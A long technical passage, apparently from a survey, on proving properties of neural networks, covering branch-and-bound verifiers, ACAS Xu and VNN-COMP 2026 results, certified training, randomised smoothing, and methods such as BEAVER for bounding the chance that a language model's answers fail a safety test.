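y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which cannot happen with intervals because they don't record how values depend on the inputs. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a verifier can adjust a to get the tightest result.

Linear relaxation is still incomplete. For example, it cannot prove that y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is true because the distance between two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum. The relaxation gives only y ≤ 1, but when both inputs are 0 the property requires y ≤ 0.5. Splitting into the same two cases proves the property, because the network is exactly linear in each case.

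*Branch and bound* combines the two remedies:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise look for a counterexample, and stop if one turns up.
3. Otherwise split the region in two and repeat the process on each part.

A verifier can split on the state of a node, as above, or on the range of an input. Halving the ranges of both x₁ and x₂ gives four squares, and plain intervals are enough to prove y ≤ 1 on each. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network and 2^3072 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

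### The worst case

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns of active and inactive nodes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10^90 patterns, far too many to check one by one. Most of them don't need to be checked. If the bounds show that a node's input is always positive or always negative in the region, the node is *stable* and needs no split. Each split also tightens the bounds on other nodes. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, all the others had become stable.

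No known method avoids exponential growth in every case, and there is good reason to think none exists. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any of the many NP-complete problems would give a fast method for all of them.

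The proof turns 3-SAT puzzles into networks. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the node ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the clauses all hold exactly when the outputs of all such nodes add up to 0. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. To exclude these, the proof uses a second sum, which adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property "no input makes both sums 0" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

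Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that reachability remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, simple specifications and very weak conditions on the weights. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the proof that solutions are quick to check to all piecewise linear networks. Shallow networks can therefore still be hard to verify in the worst case, but the networks people train may be much easier.

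### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

The best evidence on that point comes from the ACAS Xu networks, because researchers have been verifying the same ones for nine years. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with a solver called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex starts from values that may break some of the ReLU equations and repairs those equations one at a time. It splits on a node only after repairing that node five times.

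The networks are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions, each with a 116-second limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a result and a running time for every question. The 2026 times below are for Vibecheck, one of three tools that solved all 186.

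| Property | 2017 result | 2017 total time | 2026 result | 2026 typical time per network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 45 proved | 4 seconds |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 6 proved, 39 violated | 1 second |
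| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 8 hours | 42 proved, 3 violated | 3 seconds |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, other conditions: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3 hours | 42 proved, 3 violated | 3 seconds |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved | 5 hours | Proved | 6 seconds |
| 6. Consistent advice in one region | Proved | 50 hours | Proved | 8 seconds |
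| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out | – | Violated | 2 seconds |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated | 11 hours | Violated | 1 second |
| 9. Consistent advice in another region | Proved | 28 hours | Proved | 5 seconds |
| 10. Consistent advice in a third region | Proved | 6 hours | Proved | 5 seconds |

The searches that finished in 2017 took about ten days of computing in total. In 2026 the leading tools answered most of the questions in a few seconds each. Some of the gain comes from running on a GPU and from Reluplex having been a proof of concept, but a drop from 50 hours to 8 seconds comes mostly from better bounds and better choices of where to split.

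A time-out is little evidence that a property is true. Reluplex ran out of time on Property 7, for example, but the property is false, and the winning tool of 2026 found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

Property 3, which covers head-on encounters, holds on the 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested and fails on the other three. These failures do not contradict their result, because they had limited the property to those 42. But the general claim that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter is false. Violations are not always faults. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, whatever it was.

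Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that a model needs to be verified only once unless it changes. When a proof took days, engineers had a reason to avoid retraining. For networks of this size, they can now repeat every proof after each round of training.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, compared with seven that stayed to the end in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, which had from about a hundred to 138 million parameters, and a smaller track added 245 questions. Each question had a time limit, mostly between 20 seconds and several minutes.

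α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the main track's questions, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and showing that 1,182 others were violated. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a GPU, as all the best tools do, according to Ladner and colleagues.

One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 that hold. (The comparison is a little unfair to plain bounds, since the people who set some of the questions had removed the ones that simple bounds could settle.)

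Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 questions solved. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Many of the questions are about local robustness, but some cover a network's whole working range. One such set, LSNC-ReLU, is about a neural network that steers a simulated quadrotor drone. The question is whether the controller is stable, meaning that a certain measure of distance from the target state keeps falling. The two best tools settled all 80 questions, proving 68 and finding violations of the other 12. A proof of stability is closer to a claim about safe flight than anything in the ACAS Xu list, but these proofs model the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate the physics.

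### Why the number of parameters misleads

Dolcetti and colleagues describe the competition's networks as having from a few hundred to a few million parameters, against hundreds of billions for large language models. The upper end of their range is now well out of date, but size is a poor guide to difficulty anyway. These are the winning tool's results on seven sets of questions:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
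| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17 thousand–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
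| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs, so there is very little space to search. The vision transformers are about a thousandth of that size but have 3,072 inputs, and the best tool in the competition could not resolve 77 of the 200 questions about them.

The number of inputs that can change and the size of the change together determine how many nodes are unstable. If every input can move by δ, a first-layer node with weights w_i can move by up to δ Σ|w_i|. Suppose the weights are all about 0.02 and δ is 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Changing one input moves the node by less than 0.0002, but changing 3,072 inputs can move it by almost 0.5, which is enough to switch many nodes on or off. The effect builds up from layer to layer.

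This also explains the result for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. The 18 questions about it cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. When the change is small enough to leave nearly all the nodes stable, the network is close to linear in that region, and its 138 million parameters mainly make the sums longer. The result doesn't show that VGG-16 can be proved robust against large changes to its images.

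Two networks can compute exactly the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. The questions in a set called Relusplitter are about existing networks that were rewritten to make stable nodes unstable without changing any output. The two best tools still solved all 120 questions, but several others did not.

Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply computed values by each other and use exponentials, so fixing which ReLUs are active no longer makes the network linear. The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of images correctly, and the questions allow each pixel value to change by only one step out of 255.

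The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result deserves some suspicion because the people who chose the properties had removed those for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets of properties.

### Wrong answers from sound methods

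Branch and bound with correct bounds is sound, but the programs that implement it have bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes at least partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, had none.

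False alarms are easy to catch, because the organisers can run the network on the supposed counterexample. They can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a real counterexample or they know the answer in advance. Two sets of questions provide such known answers. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. The winner's only error was on SoundnessBench. Some false proofs on other sets may have gone unnoticed, so the error counts are minimums.

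For conventional code, a proof assistant's kernel solves this problem by checking the proof, so nobody has to trust the program that found it. Network verifiers are starting to adopt this approach. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one, Marabou, that can output a proof for a separate checker. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal of the competition. For now, most results of the form "no counterexample exists" depend on a large piece of optimised software being correct. Rounding can also undermine these results, because most tools analyse the network in exact arithmetic, while a real network computes with rounded numbers.

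### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error on the training examples. *Certified training* reduces an upper bound on the loss over a region around each example. The training program gets this bound by propagating intervals through the network, as in the small example. It then takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, and computes the loss as if they all occurred together. Interval arithmetic is simple enough for the usual training methods to work on it directly. The weights gradually shift so that the intervals stay narrow, which makes the properties easier to prove and more often true.

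Training on intervals lowers accuracy. The intervals are too wide, so training on them alone penalises the network for outputs it could never produce. Recent methods therefore combine the interval loss with the loss on the worst input that an attack finds. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with one of these methods. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds.

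| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

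CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes. Good networks with ordinary training classify well over 95% of them correctly. Protecting a network against changes of 2/255 of the brightness range lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Protecting it against changes of 8/255, still only about 3% of the range, lowers accuracy to 57%, and the verifier can prove protection for only about a third of the images. Few developers would accept these results in a product unless they had a strong reason to fear deliberate tampering.

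The time-outs make it hard to tell which network is better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many time-outs. If every unsettled image were robust, the wide network would reach almost 75% and the normal one less than 73%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts reached the time limit, using nearly 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Ladner and colleagues argue that better training is of limited practical value if the guarantees take too much computing to establish.

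### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* uses only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They define a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g applies f to many copies of x, each with random noise added to every pixel value, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

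Suppose f gives the label c to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. If someone changes x to x′, the noisy copies of x′ overlap heavily with those of x, so the share can't fall far. Let r be the length of the change in the ordinary geometric sense, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

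where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This is above one half, so that c keeps its majority, whenever r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the label is safe against every change shorter than 0.64, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%. The resulting guarantee is statistical but strong. As with Freivalds's algorithm, the only randomness is in the numbers that the method itself draws. The guarantee covers every change up to the given length, including changes chosen by an attacker, and assumes nothing about which images are likely.

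Because the method only runs f and counts the answers, it works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a set of large photographs in a thousand classes, and certified 49% of test images as both correctly classified and robust to changes shorter than 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71%. They removed most of the noise with an existing image-generation model, then passed the picture to an existing classifier, without retraining either one.

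The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network, so anyone who wants its protection has to deploy g and run the network many times for each image. The length 0.5 also permits only small changes across a whole image. An attacker could use all of it to change one pixel value by half the brightness range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, it allows each to change by about a third of one brightness step, which is less than the single step in the vision transformer questions. For a fixed length spread evenly, the change allowed per value shrinks as the picture grows.

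Smoothing therefore complements the competition's methods without replacing them. It handles networks that are too large for branch and bound, but its guarantee covers only changes of limited total length to one input at a time, so it can't establish that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in the head-on region. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, offer a different probabilistic method for larger networks, *conformal inference*, which uses a sample of a network's behaviour to bound its outputs.

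## What can be proved about general language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than the VGG-16 image classifier in the 2026 competition. Yet *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyses GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. The number of parameters is therefore only part of why language models are hard to verify.

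### Four obstacles

Model size does matter for any method that reasons about the weights, mainly because bounds get looser with every layer. The competition's winning tool already struggled with vision transformers of two or three layers, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers. Methods that only run the model and examine its outputs avoid this problem, since a larger model only means that each forward pass takes more compute.

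Text is a separate obstacle because it is discrete. The images near a given image form a box that a verifier can bound or split, but nothing lies halfway between two words, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Checking every prompt individually is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 prompts exactly 20 tokens long. At a billion prompts a second, checking them would take 10^91 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, the remaining 10^20 prompts would take over 3,000 years to check at the same speed. Many real prompts are also far longer than 20 tokens, since people routinely paste in whole documents.

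A language model also has a distribution of answers in place of one answer. The formula that turns scores into probabilities uses exp(z_i / T), which is always positive. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of coming next, and so every possible text has some chance of being the answer. The claim "this model never insults the user" is then false for every language model, however well its developers trained it. What one can usefully ask is how likely an insult is. (At temperature zero there is a single answer again, and a claim with "never" can be true.)

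Finally, the model generates its answer by repeated forward passes, each of which depends on the tokens picked before. A network verifier bounds one forward pass, but a 32-token answer takes 32 of them, and each prompt has 10^160 possible answers of that length. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that this number doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so a tiny language model has the same problem as a huge one. Repetition in a conventional program can be handled with a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop, but nobody has a comparable statement about a language model's half-finished answers.

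### What a verifier cannot learn from outside

Some verifiers can only send prompts to a model and read the answers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that if the input domain is every text of up to n tokens, a sound verifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of the domain.

A verifier that relies only on a model's answers must test every prompt to be sound. If it declared a property proved without testing some prompt w, it would also declare the property proved for any other model that gave the same answers to the tested prompts. One such model could give an answer to w that violates the property, and the verifier would then be wrong.

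This result applies only to a verifier that cannot look inside the model, must be certain of its conclusion, and assumes nothing about how the model's behaviour on one prompt relates to its behaviour on others. It therefore doesn't rule out the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, which look inside the networks, or statistical guarantees, which allow some chance of error.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend restricting the domain to one with a short formal description, such as all texts that match a fixed pattern. The verifier also needs a simpler description of the model that it can analyse as a whole. The head-on region for ACAS Xu has a short formal description, but nobody could prove a property of all its points just by querying the network.

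The description that Agarwal and colleagues propose is a *weighted automaton*. This is a machine with finitely many states in which every move from one state to another writes a symbol and has a weight. The probability of a text is the product of the weights along a path that writes it, added up over all such paths. Take an automaton with one state, which writes a with probability 0.5, writes b with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.2. It produces the text "ab" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The probability that its text contains no b is

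0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + …) = 0.4.

This is an exact result about infinitely many texts, and standard algorithms can compute such results for much larger automata.

Agarwal and colleagues start with a single layer to get from a transformer to an automaton. They build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and fill each cell with the model's output on the two joined. If every row is a combination of the same d rows, an automaton with d states reproduces the table exactly. If the rows are only close to such combinations, the automaton approximates the table with a known error.

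The table is far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it has about 10^10 rows and 10^20 cells, and each additional token of length multiplies the number of rows by 100,000. Agarwal and colleagues call this exponential growth a fundamental bottleneck, and they have not run the method on a real transformer. They also propose testing whether a model's sampled answers come from nearly the same distribution as a given automaton's, but the number of samples needed grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts.

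### Bounding the answers to one prompt

A verifier can prove much more if it doesn't try to cover all prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt and one automatic test that passes or fails each answer, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the model's answer passes.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER works as follows:

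1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. Choose the most probable unresolved answer, complete or partial.
3. If it is partial, run the model on it once. This gives the probability of every possible next token, and each token creates a new, longer answer, which is unresolved. If the token is the one that ends the answer, the new answer is complete.
4. If it is complete, run the test and mark the answer good or bad.
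5. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

At any moment, the lower bound is the total probability of the answers marked good, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those marked bad. The gap between them is the probability of the answers still unresolved. This is branch and bound again, but it splits the set of the model's possible answers instead of a region of inputs.

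Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" and any answer containing the word "yes" fails the test. The model starts with "No" with probability 0.75 and "Yes" with probability 0.25. (A real model would spread a little probability over all the other tokens.) An answer that starts with "Yes" fails whatever comes next, so BEAVER can mark that whole branch bad immediately. After "No", the model ends the answer with probability 0.8 and continues with "but" with probability 0.2. The complete answer "No" therefore has probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, and it passes. "No, but" has probability 0.15 and could still pass or fail, depending on what follows.

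| Forward pass | Confirmed good | Confirmed bad | Unresolved | Chance of a good answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| On the empty answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| On "No" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| On "No, but" | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.60 to 0.69 |

After two forward passes, the chance of a good answer is certain to lie between 0.60 and 0.75, because it would be 0.60 if all the unresolved answers turned out bad and 0.75 if they all turned out good. An estimate from samples doesn't give this certainty. In the last row, the model has a 0.4 probability of following "No, but" with "yes", which moves 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 into the bad column.

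Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable partial answer first is the best possible order. Extending an answer never makes it more probable, so if a partial answer has a probability above ε, every shorter partial answer it extends does too. Any method that runs the model on one partial answer at a time must process every partial answer above ε to reach the tolerance, and BEAVER processes only those.

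The probabilities of all partial answers of a given length sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, this limits the number of forward passes to fewer than 32,000, although there are 10^160 possible answers. In the experiments, the average number of forward passes was about 1,140 for one task with these settings and 540 for another.

### Results and limits of BEAVER

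Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combines a request with instructions meant to provoke a bad answer. In the privacy task, the model gets a person's name and examples of names paired with email addresses, and fails if it outputs any of 3,294 real addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the code task, it continues a C or C++ program from just before a line known to be insecure, and fails if the result matches any of 64 patterns of insecure code. In the toxicity task, it continues a sentence, and fails if the classifier Detoxify gives the answer, or any opening portion of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

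A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on the chance of passing is below 0.9, and as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9. Otherwise it is undecided.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
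| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The number of forward passes depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers, and the model's size makes little difference. On toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B needed 511 passes per prompt and Qwen3-4B needed 560, although Llama is more than 17 times as large.

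For toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling method did, using less than a quarter of the forward passes. For code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. For privacy, the two methods classified almost the same prompts as risky, but sampling took 13 times as many forward passes.

The sampling method in this comparison is unusual. It draws complete answers and adds the exact probability of each new answer to the good or the bad total. Any particular 32-token answer is extremely improbable, so the totals hardly move. Most people who sample answers would instead count the failures and compute a statistical guarantee. For Llama-3.3-70B, at least 76% of the probability on an average toxicity prompt goes to answers that fail, so a few dozen ordinary samples would be enough to show with high confidence that such a prompt is risky. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary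 sampling is that its bounds hold with certainty rather than at some confidence level.

BEAVER cuts answers off at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others, and treats whatever the model has written by then as complete, so an answer that turns toxic at the fortieth token would pass. Allowing longer answers takes a lot of computation because the probability spreads over more wordings, each of which can be below the tolerance even when together they make up much of the total. Lowering the tolerance by a factor of ten takes five to seven times as many forward passes.

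BEAVER can leave good answers undecided as well as bad ones. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. They couldn't cover all possible chains, so they sampled some and bounded only the answer that follows each one. In the toxicity test, 301 of the sampled chains reached a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as safe for one of these and as risky for nine. It left the other 291 undecided because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

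Each certificate covers one prompt. Changing a word in the request or in the instructions above it means building the tree again, which takes about two minutes. Certificates for a random sample of prompts can support a statistical guarantee about the larger set it was drawn from. Each certificate also applies only to sampling at temperature 1, not to a server that uses 0.7. It assumes that the probabilities the server reports are exact, although they can vary slightly from run to run for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero.

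Each certificate also covers only one automatic test. In the privacy task, an answer passes that test even if it gives away someone's home address or an email address that isn't on the list. By Rice's theorem, no test can decide for every program whether it is secure, so the test in the code task has to rely on patterns. BEAVER leaves specifications to whoever supplies the test, including the question of whether anyone could write a test for "harmless" at all.

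Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of tree but search it differently. They compare the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful answers. The steering is guesswork, but the result is still sound because the probability of each harmful answer found is known, and the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the chance of harm. The method gives no useful upper bound, so it can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method on 50 toxicity prompts with Gemma-3-12B. It certified 20 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

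### Model checking the text itself

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies bounded model checking to language models, limiting the number of tokens instead of loop passes. At each step, its tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, with a maximum of k tokens. It groups the remaining tokens into a single state. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the text acquires a given property.

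Researchers gave models the opening "Lolita, light of my life," and examined how likely they were to continue with text very close to Vladimir Nabokov's novel. Over five tokens, the probability was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B. The researchers also used the opening "The player won because" and counted words that refer to men or to women. Mistral-7B's text leaned male with probability 3.65% and female with probability 0.30%.

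These values are exact only for the trimmed version of the model. The second experiment set α = 0.8, so each step may discard up to a fifth of the probability, and more if the limit of k tokens takes effect. After five steps, as little as 0.8^5, or 33%, of the probability may remain. The true chance of a male-leaning text could therefore be many times 3.65%. BEAVER handles discarded tokens better by adding their probability to the upper bound. LLMChecker is also slow. Building and checking the male-leaning case for Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours and produced 255,085 states.

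### Small closed tasks

The prompt space is not a problem when the task allows only a few prompts. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb had language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters play simple games. In one, Frozen Lake, a player on a four-by-four grid tries to reach a frisbee in the far corner without falling through a hole in the ice. The ice is slippery, so the player moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways.

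The tool inserts the current position into a fixed prompt, queries the model for a move, and computes which positions could come next. It repeats this for every position the player can reach. With a fixed random seed, one query per position is enough. A model checker then calculates the exact probability that the player ends up in the water.

Four of the five language models fall into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained for the game by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral-7B, never falls in, but it never gets to the frisbee either, because it only reaches four squares and any route to the frisbee crosses at least seven. Its results are consistent with always trying to walk up, off the top of the grid, and sliding back and forth along the first row. The proof that Mistral-7B stays out of the water is correct, but the property it proves doesn't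 require reaching the frisbee.

In a second game, a taxi must reach a filling station before its fuel runs out, and three of the five models are certain to fail. In a third, a stock market simulation, Llama-3.2-3B goes bankrupt with probability 0.15 across 691 states. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning first, had not finished that game after five hours.

In effect, this method turns a language model into a lookup table and then verifies the table. It would work for larger tasks too. The ACAS Xu tables have about 450 million grid points, so a language model answering a hundred prompts a second could cover them all in 52 days. This would give a proof for every grid point, of the same kind that Boniol and colleagues obtained for the original program. The proof would hold only for one wording of the prompt, one set of weights, and a model that is given only the current encounter.

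### Proofs from an understanding of the model

BEAVER and the model checkers rely only on running the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal values, which algorithm it carries out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such explanations to write proofs. (This is Jason Gross, whereas Dennis Gross led the work on model checking.)

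The models are 151 small transformers, each with a single layer, that were trained from different random starting points. Their task is nearly the same as the array program's, which is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The property to prove is a minimum accuracy over all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs.

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the proof is as long as the record of all those calculations. Explaining how the model works allows a shorter proof. In these transformers, the attention mechanism assigns a weight to each of the four numbers, and the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The rest of the layer copies the number with the most weight. The model therefore nearly always outputs the largest number, and that number's position has little effect.

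A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), assuming the worst-case order. This reduces the number of cases from 64^4 to roughly 64^3. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace further calculations with general bounds.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
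| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| About as short, with cruder bounds on what the explanation leaves out | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further makes the losses grow quickly. An explanation never accounts for everything a network does, so a proof must allow for the unexplained remainder doing as much damage as possible. Small errors in different parts of a network mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues name this build-up of unexplained error as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

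Even so, these proofs cover the whole input domain, unlike proofs of local robustness. They are also reusable, because once people have proved that a calculation gives a valid bound for any transformer of this shape, a computer can run the calculation for each set of weights.

Later work has used the method mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, since more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and simpler ones lead to shorter proofs. Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks that had learned group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

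Someone still had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal values at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof goes through the layers in turn. If the crosscoder's description is off by at most ε after one layer, then after the next layer it is off by at most

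K × ε + (new error),

where K is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 at every layer, an error in the first layer could be 1,024 times as large ten layers later. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bound for the whole model is too loose to say anything. It is informative only within single sublayers.

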